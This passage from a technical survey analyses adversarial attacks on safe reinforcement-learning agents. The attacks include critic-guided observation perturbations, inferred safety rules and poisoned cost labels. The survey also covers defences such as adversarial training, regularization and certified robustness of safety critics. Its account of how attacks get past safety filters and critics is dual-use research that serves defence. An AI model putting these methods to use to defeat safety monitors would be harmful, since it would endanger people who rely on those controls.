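A critic can also be a poor guide for an attack because it doesn't measure safety alone. Jiang and colleagues train some agents on a single value, the lower of a goal margin and a safety margin. If a robot has not reached its goal, the goal margin might be −2 and the safety margin 0.3, so the combined value is −2. An attack that lowers this value pushes the robot further from its goal and may never affect its safety. On a navigation task with ε = 0.10, an attack guided by such a critic caused violations in 7.2 percent of runs, compared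 with 20.8 percent for the attacker who knew only the rule.

The result was different in Cart-Pole, where a controller must keep a pole upright on a moving cart. At ε = 0.03, an attacker trained only to reduce reward made the controller break its rule in every run, while the rule-based attacker did so in 46 percent of runs. Guidance about safety is less valuable to an attacker when poor performance is itself unsafe, and losing reward in Cart-Pole generally means dropping the pole.

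An attacker who doesn't know the exact rule may be able to infer it. In *Vulnerability Exploration of Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems via STL Mining*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) start from a template such as "stay between two walls" and estimate the missing numbers from 100 recorded episodes. For walls at −1 and 1, the estimates were −1.009 and 1.009. The attacker must still choose the template by hand, and a bad choice can hide the most important weaknesses. The resulting attack interferes only when the safety margin is unusually small compared with its recent values.

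In that study, the Maximum Cost attack scored between 0.00 and 0.01 on a measure of damage per unit of perturbation, no better than random noise. The best rule-based attack scored 0.57, 0.23 and 0.28 on the three tasks at the largest budgets. Problems with the comparison weaken it as evidence against using critics to guide attacks. The printed formula for the Maximum Cost attack maximizes the negative of the critic's output, which would make the agent safer. It also scores the action in the false state rather than the true one. The code may differ from the formula. The reported scores also don't fit the stated definition of the measure, since an average cost of 400 at a budget of 0.20 would give a score of 2,000.

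### Guide, gatekeeper and teacher

An attacker can use the agent's own critic to guide attacks on the policy. Keeping that critic secret offers little protection, because the attacker can instead train another critic, use the safety rule or learn from recordings of safe behavior. All of these attacks cause harm through the policy's reaction to a false observation, so a successful attack reveals a weakness in the policy, regardless of what guided it.

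For critics that approve or block actions, no published experiment appears to directly compare attacks on the critic and the policy of the same agent. As in the example of the car near a wall, the critic is the more important target when the policy relies on it to stay safe or when the attacker wants to immobilize the agent.

A direct test would give false observations to the critic alone, the policy alone and both together, searching separately for the best attack in each case. It would record the smallest attack budget that causes a safety violation and the smallest that causes an unnecessary stop. Also testing the agent without the critic's filter would show whether the critic protects the agent more than it exposes the agent to attack.

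During training, whether the critic is a weaker point than the policy depends on what the attacker controls. If the attacker can falsify only the cost labels, they can influence the policy only through the critic and the multiplier, which makes the critic a natural weak point. An attacker who controls the whole training process can plant a backdoor directly in the policy, as in *PNAct*. Poisoned human preferences make the comparison harder, because an inaccurate critic doesn't always produce an unsafe policy.

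It also appears that no study has directly compared the critic and the policy as targets during training. Researchers could start by training three PPO-Lagrangian agents. The first would have false costs only in the critic's targets, and the second would have the same false costs only in the multiplier's updates. The third would learn from true costs while the attacker corrupts its policy updates directly. Counting each agent's true violations after training would show how much of the damage passes through the critic.

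## Training critics and policies to withstand attack

Developers can prepare an agent for false observations by producing them during training. In adversarial training, the agent gathers experience while under attack and learns from the resulting violations. In state-adversarial regularization, the agent learns from true observations, but a penalty discourages its policy from changing its output when an observation changes slightly. Both methods make the policy more resistant to attack, but the critic still learns from true states, so neither method prepares a safety filter's critic to evaluate false ones.

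### Adversarial training step by step

Liu and colleagues, who introduced the Maximum Cost and Maximum Reward attacks, also trained agents against them. They look for the policy that solves

maximize J_R(π∘ν) subject to J_C(π∘ν) ≤ d, for every allowed attack ν

In practice, the algorithm trains against one attacker at a time. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment while the attacker replaces every observation s with a false one, s̃. The training data contain the true states, the actions the policy chose after reading s̃, and the rewards and costs that followed.
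2. PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy and the multiplier λ from these data. If the attacked agent exceeded the cost limit, λ rises.
3. The algorithm retrains the critics that guide the attacker, because the new policy has different weaknesses.
4. The perturbation budget ε rises slightly, until it reaches its final value.

The attacker's budget starts small because a strong attacker could prevent an untrained agent from exploring and make it too cautious. Liu and colleagues warn that the method may be unstable on complex problems and could be expensive outside simulation, since someone has to attack the agent while it collects data.

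They justify learning values from attacked data with a proof about the Bellman equation, which for an attacked agent becomes

V_C(s) = E[ c + γ V_C(s′) ], with the action drawn from π(ν(s))

They prove that updating with this equation is a contraction, meaning that each exact update multiplies the largest error across all states by at most γ. With γ = 0.995, an error of 40 falls to at most 0.27 after 1,000 updates. The estimates therefore converge to the true cost under that attacker. But the proof assumes a fixed attacker and policy, while training changes both in every round, so it doesn't show that training leads to a robust policy.

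Liu and colleagues also point out that a policy that stays within its cost limit under the Maximum Cost attack is safe under every attack with the same budget. This is true if the attack finds the highest possible cost, which the practical version doesn't. In Drone-Circle, where the limit was 5, agents trained against the Maximum Cost attack had an average cost of 0.9 under that attack but 11.2 under the Maximum Reward attack.

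### State-adversarial regularization

The regularized policy minimizes

ordinary training loss + κ · max D( π(s), π(s̃) ) over all s̃ within distance ε of s

where κ sets the strength of the penalty and D measures how much the policy's action probabilities change. A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the policy draws its acceleration from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5, and a false observation moves the mean from 0.1 to 0.4, the divergence is 0.3²/(2 × 0.5²) = 0.18. Liu and colleagues use an attack to search for the worst s̃, and compare three versions based on the action-difference, Maximum Cost and Maximum Reward attacks.

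Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, correct the theory behind the penalty. They prove that an attack can reduce the expected reward by at most

2 R_m/(1 − γ)² × the average change in action probabilities

where R_m is the largest reward, in absolute value, that a single step can have. With R_m = 1 and γ = 0.99, the constant is 20,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total can't exceed 100, so the bound says nothing unless the average change is below 0.5 percent. It explains why the penalty should help, but not how strong the penalty needs to be.

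They therefore adjust κ automatically, much as PPO-Lagrangian adjusts λ, and test each method on three simulated robots against 2,328 trained attackers per robot. On a two-legged walker, a regularized agent with a fixed κ earned a reward of 6,129 without an attack and 401 under the most damaging type of attack. With the automatic κ, it earned 5,763 and 3,866. On a one-legged hopper, the automatic version earned slightly less under attack than the fixed version, 1,074 compared with 1,129. These agents had no safety constraint, but the results show that regularization can fail badly when tested against many attackers.

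A smooth policy can also be unsafe. Suppose a car's speed limit is 1.00 and its policy sets the acceleration to k × (0.98 − speed reading). Without an attack, the car settles at 0.98. If an attacker always lowers the reading by 0.05, the car settles at 1.03 for any positive k. Regularization favors a smaller k, which makes the car take longer to exceed the limit but doesn't change its final speed.

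During adversarial training, the policy incurs the cost of driving at 1.03, so it can learn to aim for 0.95 instead. The car then stays within the limit under an attack with ε = 0.05, but drives 0.03 slower when there is no attack. An attack with ε = 0.10 would still take it to 1.05.

### Results with matched budgets

Liu and colleagues used the same ε in training and testing, with five random seeds per method. The table shows average reward and cost in Car-Circle.

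| Training | Reward, no attack | Cost, no attack | Cost, Maximum Cost attack | Cost, Maximum Reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 447 | 1.3 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| With random noise | 430 | 0.1 | 70.9 | 95.2 |
| Regularized, action difference | 436 | 0.3 | 126.3 | 94.2 |
| Regularized, Maximum Cost | 439 | 0.3 | 91.1 | 87.6 |
| Regularized, Maximum Reward | 420 | 0.3 | 99.3 | 83.9 |
| Adversarial, Maximum Cost | 270 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 9.0 |
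| Adversarial, Maximum Reward | 275 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

Adversarial training almost eliminated the cost incurred under the Maximum Cost attack, while all three regularized agents did worse than the ordinarily trained agent. This may be because the regularized agents kept driving competently under attack. The Maximum Reward attack reduced the ordinary agent's reward to 296, but the agent regularized with the action-difference attack earned 469, so it still pursued the rewarding path outside the safe region.

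Without an attack, the safer agents lost 39 to 40 percent of their reward, while the regularized agents lost only 2 to 6 percent. Across all six tasks, adversarial training reduced the unattacked reward by 10 to 56 percent, with the largest loss in Drone-Circle. This reduction is consistent with the agents learning to stay farther from the boundary.

Regularization helped in some tasks. In Car-Run, the action-difference version reduced the cost under the Maximum Cost attack from 184 to 14, and the Maximum Cost version reduced it to 3. But four of the 12 agents regularized with the Maximum Cost or Maximum Reward attack earned less than 30 percent of the ordinary agent's reward, and three earned almost nothing. An agent that hardly moves may have a low cost under attack, so Liu and colleagues exclude these agents when they rank the methods.

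The choice of training attack also mattered. In five of the six tasks, agents trained against Maximum Reward had a lower cost under the worse of the two critic-guided attacks than agents trained against Maximum Cost. Training with random noise did not adequately replace training against these attacks. In Drone-Run, noise-trained agents had a cost of only 0.04 under the Maximum Cost attack but 33 under the Maximum Reward attack, so testing them only with Maximum Cost would have made them look safe.

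### A later test with the opposite result

Fan and colleagues used their attack, which is learned from recordings of safe behavior, to test defended agents that Liu and colleagues had released. The table gives the average cost per episode at ε = 0.10. Fan and colleagues left out one agent whose reward was close to zero without an attack.

| Training | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
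| Ordinary | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| With random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Adversarial, Maximum Cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Adversarial, Maximum Reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Regularized, action difference | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Regularized, Maximum Cost | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Regularized, Maximum Reward | 31.3 | 13.8 | Excluded |

In Car-Circle, the adversarially trained agents still had a cost of about 65, while the agent regularized with the Maximum Cost attack had a cost of 0.8. When the attacker could use that agent's own gradients, its cost rose to 7.5, still far below 91.

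The lower costs again came with lower reward. Fan and colleagues report that a regularized agent earned an unattacked reward of 553 in Drone-Run, 51 percent less than the ordinary agent's 1,137. They give no such figures for the adversarially trained agents or for Car-Circle, so their results don't show which defense offers more safety for a given loss of reward.

In Drone-Run, the attacker's surrogate was a poor substitute for the ordinary agent, which misleadingly makes adversarial training appear to reduce safety. When the attack used the ordinary agent's own gradients, it caused a cost of 267, higher than that of any defended agent in the table.

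### Why the two studies disagree

Fan and colleagues tested the agents with larger budgets than they had faced in training. A test budget of ε = 0.10 was twice the training budget for the car (0.05) and four times that for the drone (0.025). A safety margin learned for the smaller budget may be too narrow for the larger one, as in the speed example. This could explain why adversarially trained agents did badly, but not why regularized agents did better.

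Part of that improvement may come from the choice of attack, since an agent can resist an attack guided by Fan and colleagues' learned score and still be vulnerable to one guided by a cost critic. In Car-Circle, using the agent's own gradients raised the cost only to 7.5, so the poor surrogate is not the main explanation there.

The results may depend just as much on which trained agent is tested. Fan and colleagues tested one agent per defense and task. In Liu and colleagues' Car-Run results, agents regularized with the Maximum Reward attack had an average cost of 25.7 under the Maximum Cost attack, with a standard deviation of 51.5. These figures would result if one of the five seeds produced a cost of about 129 and the other four produced none. In that case, testing only one agent would have suggested either complete protection or almost none.

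The test conditions may differ in other ways. Without an attack, the ordinary Drone-Run agent earned a reward of 1,137 in the later study and 346 in the earlier one. Longer episodes could explain the higher reward, but they would also give cost more time to accumulate.

The evidence for adversarial training is stronger at the budget used in training, because it covers six tasks with five seeds each. It doesn't show that the protection extends to larger budgets. The result of 0.8 shows that some regularized agents can resist one strong attack, but regularization may not reliably produce such agents. To settle the question, researchers would need to run both attacks on the same agents, with several seeds per defense and budgets above and below the training value.

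A result from Car-Run suggests that a safety margin matters more than the method that produces it. Fan and colleagues attacked agents trained with the constrained algorithm FOCOPS. These agents drove more slowly than the ordinary PPO-Lagrangian agent and earned less reward (721 to 794, compared with 853). They had no special defense, yet the attack caused no cost at ε = 0.10 or below, even when the attacker had access to their gradients. At ε = 0.20, it caused a cost of 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the ordinary agent.

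Fan and colleagues also tried to protect agents by corrupting the recordings from which the attacker learns. They added noise to observations or actions, or replaced up to half of the episodes with random behavior. In Drone-Circle, this reduced the agent's safety cost under attack in 14 of 15 cases, but it also made the recordings much less useful for training other agents. In Drone-Run, it sometimes increased the safety cost under attack, to as much as 25 times its original level. Corrupting the recordings also offers little protection if the attacker can get recordings of another safe agent.

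### Learning the worst-case cost

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, train agents to resist attacks whose perturbations are correlated over time. One of their examples is a light that shines into a car's camera and slowly becomes brighter, so that the car drifts out of its lane without any sudden change in the image. If p_t is the perturbation at time t, the attacker must satisfy

‖p_t − p_{t−1}‖ ≤ ε̄_t, where ε̄_t = ε̄_{t−1} + α‖p_{t−1}‖

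and α lies between 0 and 1. The allowed change between steps therefore grows as the attack continues. Suppose ε = 0.05, α = 0.5 and the allowed change starts at 0.01. An attacker who starts with no perturbation can reach the full 0.05 by the third step. By the sixth, the allowed change exceeds 0.10, the largest possible difference between two perturbations within the budget, so the rule has no further effect. Every correlated attack is also one that the ordinary budget already allows, which means that a defense against all attacks within the budget would cover it.

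TCRL aims for this broader protection with a worst-case cost critic, defined by

Q_w(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[ max over a′ in Ω(s′) of Q_w(s′, a′) ]

where Ω(s′) contains every action the policy could choose if an attacker changed its observation of s′ by up to ε. Verification tools compute the lowest and highest value of each action coordinate, and the critic considers everything between them. Training then applies the cost limit to the worst-case estimate instead of the ordinary one.

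For example, suppose the current step has no cost and the policy's usual next action has a future cost of 2. False observations could make it take other actions, with future costs of 1 or 12. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1.98 for an ordinary cost critic and 11.88 for the worst-case critic. The calculation needs no simulated attacker, because Ω already includes every action an attacker could make the policy take.

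Xu and colleagues prove that the operator is a contraction whose solution is the worst-case cost. But their proof and their printed loss for training the critic both take the minimum over Ω. The minimum is the worst case for a reward but the best case for a cost, so in the example the target would be 0.99. The code may use the maximum, but a critic trained with the printed loss would tend to underestimate danger.

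The worst-case critic hardens only the policy, because it estimates what false observations could make the policy do from a true state.

TCRL also limits how strongly successive rewards correlate and how quickly the distribution of recent rewards changes. Xu and colleagues added these limits to keep attackers from predicting the reward, although an attacker with access to the agent's networks wouldn't need to predict it. When they removed the limits, the agents earned less reward under attack but stayed about as safe. When they instead removed the worst-case cost constraint, the cost rose in all four tasks, for example from 0.2 to 20.5 in Car-Run.

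The table compares TCRL with agents trained against the Maximum Cost attack. The correlated attack combines the worst-case cost critic with a reward critic to raise cost and lower reward at the same time.

| Task | Adversarial training, correlated attack | TCRL, correlated attack | Adversarial training, Maximum Cost | TCRL, Maximum Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 25.3 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 15.6 |
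| Ball-Run | 29.3 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Car-Run | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

Xu and colleagues report that TCRL reduces cost by up to 190.77 times. The figure comes from Car-Run, where noise-trained agents had a cost of 34.52 under the correlated attack and TCRL agents had 0.18, a difference of about 190.8 times the TCRL cost. Adversarially trained agents had a cost of 0.36 in that task, and the difference between their cost and TCRL's is less than the standard deviation of either result. TCRL's advantage is much clearer in the two Ball tasks.

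The Maximum Cost attack did more damage to TCRL agents than the correlated attack in every task, so an attacker would have no reason to use the correlated one against them. The correlated attack was supposed to lower the agents' rewards but raised them in all four tasks, so it was far from optimal. Judged by the highest cost under any tested attack, TCRL was safer than adversarial training in the Ball tasks but less safe in the Car tasks.

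Compared with ordinary training, TCRL reduced the reward without an attack by 7 to 17 percent, while adversarial training reduced it by 6 to 31 percent. Andam and colleagues tested WocaR-RL, a similar method that learns the worst-case reward, and their results suggest that this kind of critic may also need regularization. On the walker, WocaR-RL alone received a reward of 185 under the most damaging type of attack, and 4,444 when combined with the regularization penalty.

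### Training for the most dangerous moments

In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue that constant attacks give a driving agent too little experience of normal traffic. In their method, CARRL, the attacker can falsify only five of an episode's 30 observations. It learns when to attack and what acceleration to induce, and gets a reward only if the car crashes. The driving agent gets a reward for speed and a penalty for crashing.

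Because attacked steps are rare, CARRL stores them separately and uses them for half of each training batch. It combines this adversarial training with regularization, requiring the average KL divergence between the policy's action distributions under true and false observations to stay below 0.1 on these steps. CARRL hardens the policy, and its critics estimate the combined driving reward rather than a separate safety cost.

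Wei and colleagues tested it on left turns across simulated traffic. The table shows the percentage of episodes with a collision. SAC-Lagrangian is a constrained agent trained without attacks.

| Budget ε | PPO | SAC-Lagrangian | CARRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| 0.03 | 82.2 | 31.8 | 3.7 |
| 0.05 | 87.3 | 50.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.07 | 90.0 | 61.3 | 38.7 |

The abstract's claim that CARRL reduces the collision rate by at least 22.66 percent refers to percentage points. At the largest budget, the rate falls from 61.33 to 38.67 percent, a relative reduction of 37 percent. The sharp rise in the collision rate between budgets of 0.05 and 0.07 suggests that this defense also has a limited margin.

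Without an attack, CARRL drove more slowly than any other agent, averaging 10.98 m/s compared with 12.97 m/s for PPO, so it is unclear how much of the protection comes from slower driving. Under attacks at every step, CARRL had fewer collisions than a version trained against such attacks, but it also completed fewer turns, so it must have left more turns unfinished without a collision.

### Repairing the critic and the policy together

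Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, propose a way to correct both networks after training. Their safety critic estimates the smallest future safety margin under the current policy, so a negative value means that the policy will fail. A counterexample is a starting state from which the policy does fail. The repair works as follows:

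1. A search tool looks for counterexamples.
2. The algorithm retrains the critic until it gives a negative value to every known counterexample that still leads to failure.
3. It changes the policy to earn as much reward as possible while the critic's value for every known counterexample is zero or higher.
4. It simulates the new policy from those states, and repeats the second and third steps if any of them still leads to failure.
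5. The tool searches for new counterexamples, and the process repeats until it finds none.

Suppose a robot hits a wall from a certain starting state, but the critic gives that state a value of 0.2. A policy update that relies on the critic would not correct this failure. Once the critic's value falls below zero, its gradient can be used to make the policy safer. Boetius and Leue use a critic because differentiating through a whole simulated episode takes a lot of computation and tends to produce extremely large gradients.

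If the search tool can find a counterexample for every unsafe policy and the process ends, the final policy is safe from every starting state. But the process may never end, because the critic can forget an old failure and allow the policy to return to its earlier behavior. Boetius and Leue suggest keeping the old unsafe episodes in the critic's training data to prevent this loop. They report no experiments.

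The repair hardens both networks against known failures, but the guarantee covers only the policy, and only when its observations are true. The critic may still be wrong about states that never appeared as counterexamples, so a developer can't assume it will work as a filter. To cover observation attacks, the search would have to include false observations as well as starting states, and the critic would have to learn the costs of the attacked policy.

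### Training against physical disturbances

Rao and colleagues train a safety critic and a policy against an adversary that disturbs the system's motion, for example by pushing a robot. The adversary chooses its disturbance after seeing the agent's action. The safety critic estimates the smallest future safety margin under the current policy and the adversary's response. A joint critic estimates future reward but caps it at the safety critic's value. If an action has an estimated future reward of 30 but a safety value of −5, its joint value is close to −5, so the policy learns to avoid it.

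The cap could also discourage safe actions whose margin is small. Rao and colleagues therefore multiply the margin by a constant K, which is large enough if

K ≥ (2 − γ) R_max / ((1 − γ) δ)

where R_max is the largest reward per step and δ is the smallest safety value, before multiplication, that any safe policy in their analysis can have. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and δ = 0.1, K must be at least 1,010. They warn that such large values can make training numerically unstable.

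For problems small enough to store every value in a table, learning provably converges to the highest-reward safe policy under certain conditions. One condition is that the safety critic learns faster than the joint critic, so that it can keep up with changes in the policy. The neural-network version does not have this strict guarantee.

In 11 simulated robot tasks with an adversary, that version had an average cost of at most 0.03 per episode. A conventional safety filter kept it at or below 0.35, but earned less reward in ten of the tasks. In one hopping task, the filtered agent earned 1,170 and the jointly trained agent 3,267. The method's main advantage over the filter is therefore higher reward with similar safety.

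This training makes both the critic and the policy more robust to physical disturbances, but it assumes that both receive the true state. It could also protect the policy from some false observations, because an observation that makes the policy brake less has the same effect as a disturbance that weakens its braking. The disturbances in training would have to be at least as large as the changes in action that an attacker could cause.

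## Certified robustness for safety critics

An agent trained to withstand attack can still fail against an attack that nobody tried. A certificate rules this out by proving that some quantity stays within a bound for every perturbation within a stated budget. But several kinds of proof could be called a certificate of a safety critic, and they protect against different failures.

### Stable outputs, bounded cost and valid safety functions

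An output-stability certificate proves that the critic's estimate for an action changes by at most a stated amount when the observation changes within the attacker's budget. A cost certificate proves that the attacked agent's total cost stays below a stated value. A validity certificate proves that, under the system's true dynamics and without an attacker, the agent can stay out of danger from every state the learned safety function rates as safe.

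None of these guarantees implies another. A critic that outputs a failure probability of 0.1 for every observation is stable, but a filter that relies on it will let a car drive into a wall. A policy that keeps the car parked incurs no cost under any attack, even if its critic is untrained and erratic.

A valid function can also be unstable and lead to a crash. Suppose a car can brake at 5 m/s². At speed v it needs v²/10 meters to stop, so at distance x from a wall its exact safety margin is x − v²/10. At 10 m/s and 11 m from the wall, the margin is 1 m, so the car must start braking within the next meter. If an attacker adds 3 m to the distance reading, the margin appears to be 4 m. A filter that brakes only when the apparent margin reaches zero will start braking 7 m from the wall, and the car will hit it at about 5.5 m/s.

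Poisoning certificates, such as those in Wu and colleagues' *COPA*, bound the effect of corrupted training data but don't cover false observations at run time.

### Bound propagation

To certify output stability, a designer needs limits on what the network can output for any observation within the attacker's budget. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) computes such limits while the agent acts. The agent has a reward critic and a few discrete actions. The true state must lie within the attacker's budget of the observation, so the agent calculates a guaranteed lower limit on each action's value over that range and takes the action with the highest limit. It would choose an action with an estimated value of 6 and a lower limit of 4 over one with an estimated value of 10 and a lower limit of −5.

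With a cost critic or a failure-probability critic, a filter would instead need an upper bound on the critic's estimate, and would accept an action only if that bound was below the threshold.

Computing exact limits on a network's output is NP-complete, so it can take too long for a robot acting in real time. Everett and colleagues therefore use approximate limits that are never too optimistic. Their networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's input has the same sign over the whole range, the unit is linear there and needs no approximation. If the input can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, they enclose the unit's output between two parallel lines with slope u/(u − l). Combining these lines layer by layer gives linear limits on the network's output.

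Suppose a tiny critic estimates risk from a distance reading x as ReLU(1.2 − x) − ReLU(1 − x). The reading is 0.9 m and the attack's perturbation budget is 0.3 m, so the true distance is between 0.6 and 1.2 m. The filter's threshold is 0.3.

| Method | Upper limit on the estimate | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Separate range for each unit | 0.60 | Block |
| Parallel lines | 0.33 | Block |
| Parallel lines, range split at 0.9 m | 0.27 | Accept |
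| Lower line with slope 1 | 0.20 | Accept |
| Exact maximum | 0.20 | Accept |

Bounding each unit separately gives a loose overall bound because it combines the first unit's output at 0.6 m with the second unit's output at 1 m or more, even though both units take the same distance as input. Linear bounds preserve this shared dependence on distance.

The last two improvements in the table come from α,β-CROWN, a later version of the CROWN tool that GUARDIAN uses. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that α,β-CROWN can give the lower line any slope between 0 and 1. If the limits are still inconclusive, it splits the range and tries again on each part. It can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor.

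Tight bounds can't correct an inaccurate critic. If the network underestimates the danger at every distance from 0.6 to 1.2 m, bound propagation will prove that the filter accepts the action throughout that range.

### Randomized smoothing

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, note that the method of Everett and colleagues suits only low-dimensional environments. They instead replace the critic with a smoothed version, which averages its estimates over many noisy copies of the observation:

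Q̃(s, a) = E[ Q(s + Δ, a) ]

Each coordinate of the noise Δ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the original critic's outputs always lie between V_min and V_max, the smoothed critic has a Lipschitz constant of at most

L = (V_max − V_min)/σ × √(2/π)

however erratic the original critic is. Liu and colleagues' one-step cost bound also depends on a Lipschitz constant, but here the designer controls it by choosing σ.

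For a failure-probability critic with outputs between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.1, L is 10 × 0.798 = 7.98. Suppose the smoothed estimate is 0.1 and the filter's threshold is 0.2. The certified radius is then 0.1/7.98, or about 0.0125, and no smaller change to the observation can raise the estimate to the threshold.

The constant L assumes the same maximum slope everywhere, but a smoothed estimate close to 0 or 1 can't change that quickly. A tighter formula uses Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution:

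radius = σ (Φ⁻¹(0.2) − Φ⁻¹(0.1)) = 0.1 × (−0.84 + 1.28) = 0.044

The formula in *CROP* also contains a factor of ½, because it compares the values of two actions and a perturbation can change both. A filter compares a value to a fixed threshold, so its formula doesn't need this factor.

The filter can apply this result to an observation that an attacker may have changed. If the smoothed estimate at the received observation is 0.1 and the attacker changed the observation by less than 0.044, the smoothed estimate at the true state is below 0.2.

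But this result covers the smoothed estimate, not the true risk. Suppose an action is certain to fail in a strip of states 0.025 wide and is harmless everywhere else. In the middle of the strip, an exact critic gives a risk of 1, but the smoothed estimate with σ = 0.1 is only 0.1 because most of the noisy copies fall outside the strip. The certificate then guarantees that the filter will approve an action that is certain to fail, despite any attack within the radius.

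The radius is also small for observations with many readings, because it limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. In Fan and colleagues' physical robot test, that length could reach 1.14. Certifying robustness to a perturbation of that length with the same smoothed estimate and threshold would require σ = 2.6, which could blur the difference between safe and dangerous states. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, agents playing the Atari game Freeway tolerated noise up to σ = 1.0, but the suitable range for most Pong agents was 0.01 to 0.03.

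Averaging also takes computation. If the measured average over 10,000 noisy copies is 0.1, the true average is at most 0.115 with 99 percent confidence, which reduces the radius to 0.036. With 1,000 copies, the radius falls to 0.020. A filter that acts 15 times a second would need 150,000 critic evaluations a second to check one action per step with 10,000 copies.

### From reward certificates to cost certificates

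Smoothing can also limit an attacker's effect on a whole episode. A smoothed policy adds fresh noise to every observation before choosing an action. If the attacker's changes are small compared with the noise, the distribution of noisy observations is nearly the same as it would be without an attack, so the distribution of outcomes can't change much.

*CROP* includes a certificate of this kind for reward. For an episode of H steps in which each perturbation has length at most ε, the p-th percentile of the attacked reward is at least the p′-th percentile of the reward without an attack, where

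p′ = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ )

With H = 100, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the term ε√H/σ equals 1. The median reward under attack is then at least the 16th percentile of the unattacked reward, which the designer can measure by running the smoothed policy many times.

Like COPA's reward certificate, this one doesn't limit cost. To bound cost from above, the designer must record the true cost of each episode and apply the theorem to its negative, which changes the minus sign in the formula to a plus. In the example, the median cost under attack is at most the 84th percentile of the unattacked cost. To guarantee that 95 percent of attacked episodes have a cost of at most 25, the designer would have to show that 99.6 percent of unattacked episodes stay within that limit. Longer episodes make this much harder. With H = 1,000, even the bound on the median attacked cost depends on the 99.9th percentile of the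 unattacked cost.

The constraint in a CMDP limits the average cost, which needs a different calculation. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, use the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If ε is now the total length of the perturbation over the episode, an attack can shift the distribution of what the policy reads by at most 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1. If the total cost lies between 0 and b, it follows that

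J_C(attacked) ≤ J_C(unattacked) + b (2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1)

With an unattacked cost of 5, b = 100, σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 5 + 19.7 = 24.7. But if the attacker can change each of 200 observations by 0.05, the combined change has length 0.71 and the limit exceeds 100, so it is useless.

Li and colleagues certify a risk-sensitive objective instead of the average. They extend ReCePS, a method that Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* to certify total reward directly and to cover perturbations measured in ways other than Euclidean length. For total reward R, the new objective is

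(1/β) log E[ exp(βR) ], with β below zero

For small β, this is roughly the average reward plus β/2 times the variance, so it penalizes unpredictable outcomes. The corresponding measure for a total cost C is (1/k) log E[exp(kC)], where k = −β. The policy described earlier, with no cost in nine episodes and 200 in the tenth, has an average cost of 20, but with k = 0.01 its risk-sensitive cost is 49.4. A policy with a cost of 20 in every episode has a risk-sensitive cost of 20. The risk-sensitive cost is never below the average, so an upper bound on it is also an upper bound on the average.

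Searching every attack directly is too hard, so Li and colleagues consider a larger set containing every distribution of episodes within a certain distance of the unattacked one. Finding the worst case in this set is a convex problem with two variables. They estimate the worst case from sampled episodes and adjust the estimate so that the bound holds with 99 percent confidence.

The certificates covered two control tasks and a machine maintenance problem whose costs were recast as negative rewards. Agents trained to avoid risk generally had better certificates than ordinary agents, especially at large budgets, but too much caution made the certificates worse. In a simulated lunar landing, the certified reward improved as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. In the maintenance problem, cautious agents repair the machine when it is less worn, so a false reading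 of a badly worn machine is less likely to make them postpone the repair.

The derivation assumes the attacker changes only the first observation. Earlier work that Li and colleagues review gives this assumption some support. For Gaussian noise and a total Euclidean budget, that work reduced the worst case to an attacker who uses the whole budget at the first step. Li and colleagues' printed pseudocode also applies the exponential at every time step instead of once to the total. This would compute a different quantity, though the actual code may differ.

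### Certifying safety with a simulator

Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, prove that no attack within the budget can bring the agent into an unsafe state during a fixed number of steps, which is closer to what a designer wants. They define safety by the true state, such as the positions of the cars, because nobody can write a useful safety rule for raw pixels.

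Their agents each have two networks: a perception network that estimates the state from an image, and a Q-network that chooses an action from that estimate. They call the approach partially supervised because the perception network learns from true states, which are available in training but not after deployment.

The certification algorithm, TASC, needs a simulator and a known starting state. It first runs the agent without an attack and returns a budget of zero if even that run is unsafe. Then it works through a list of increasing budgets. For each one:

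1. It computes a range for each part of the state estimate that the perception network could produce from any allowed image.
2. It computes limits on the Q-values over those ranges and lists every action that could come out on top.
3. It simulates each of those actions and repeats the process from the states they lead to.
4. If any branch reaches an unsafe state, it stops and returns the previous budget.

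Suppose a car will still brake if every pixel changes by one brightness level out of 255, but might keep its speed if every pixel changes by two. At the larger budget, TASC must also simulate the branch in which the car keeps its speed. If that branch leads to a collision four steps later, the certified budget is 1/255.

The certified budget is never too large, provided the list of actions in the second step is complete. It may be too small, because the limits can include actions that no real attack could cause.

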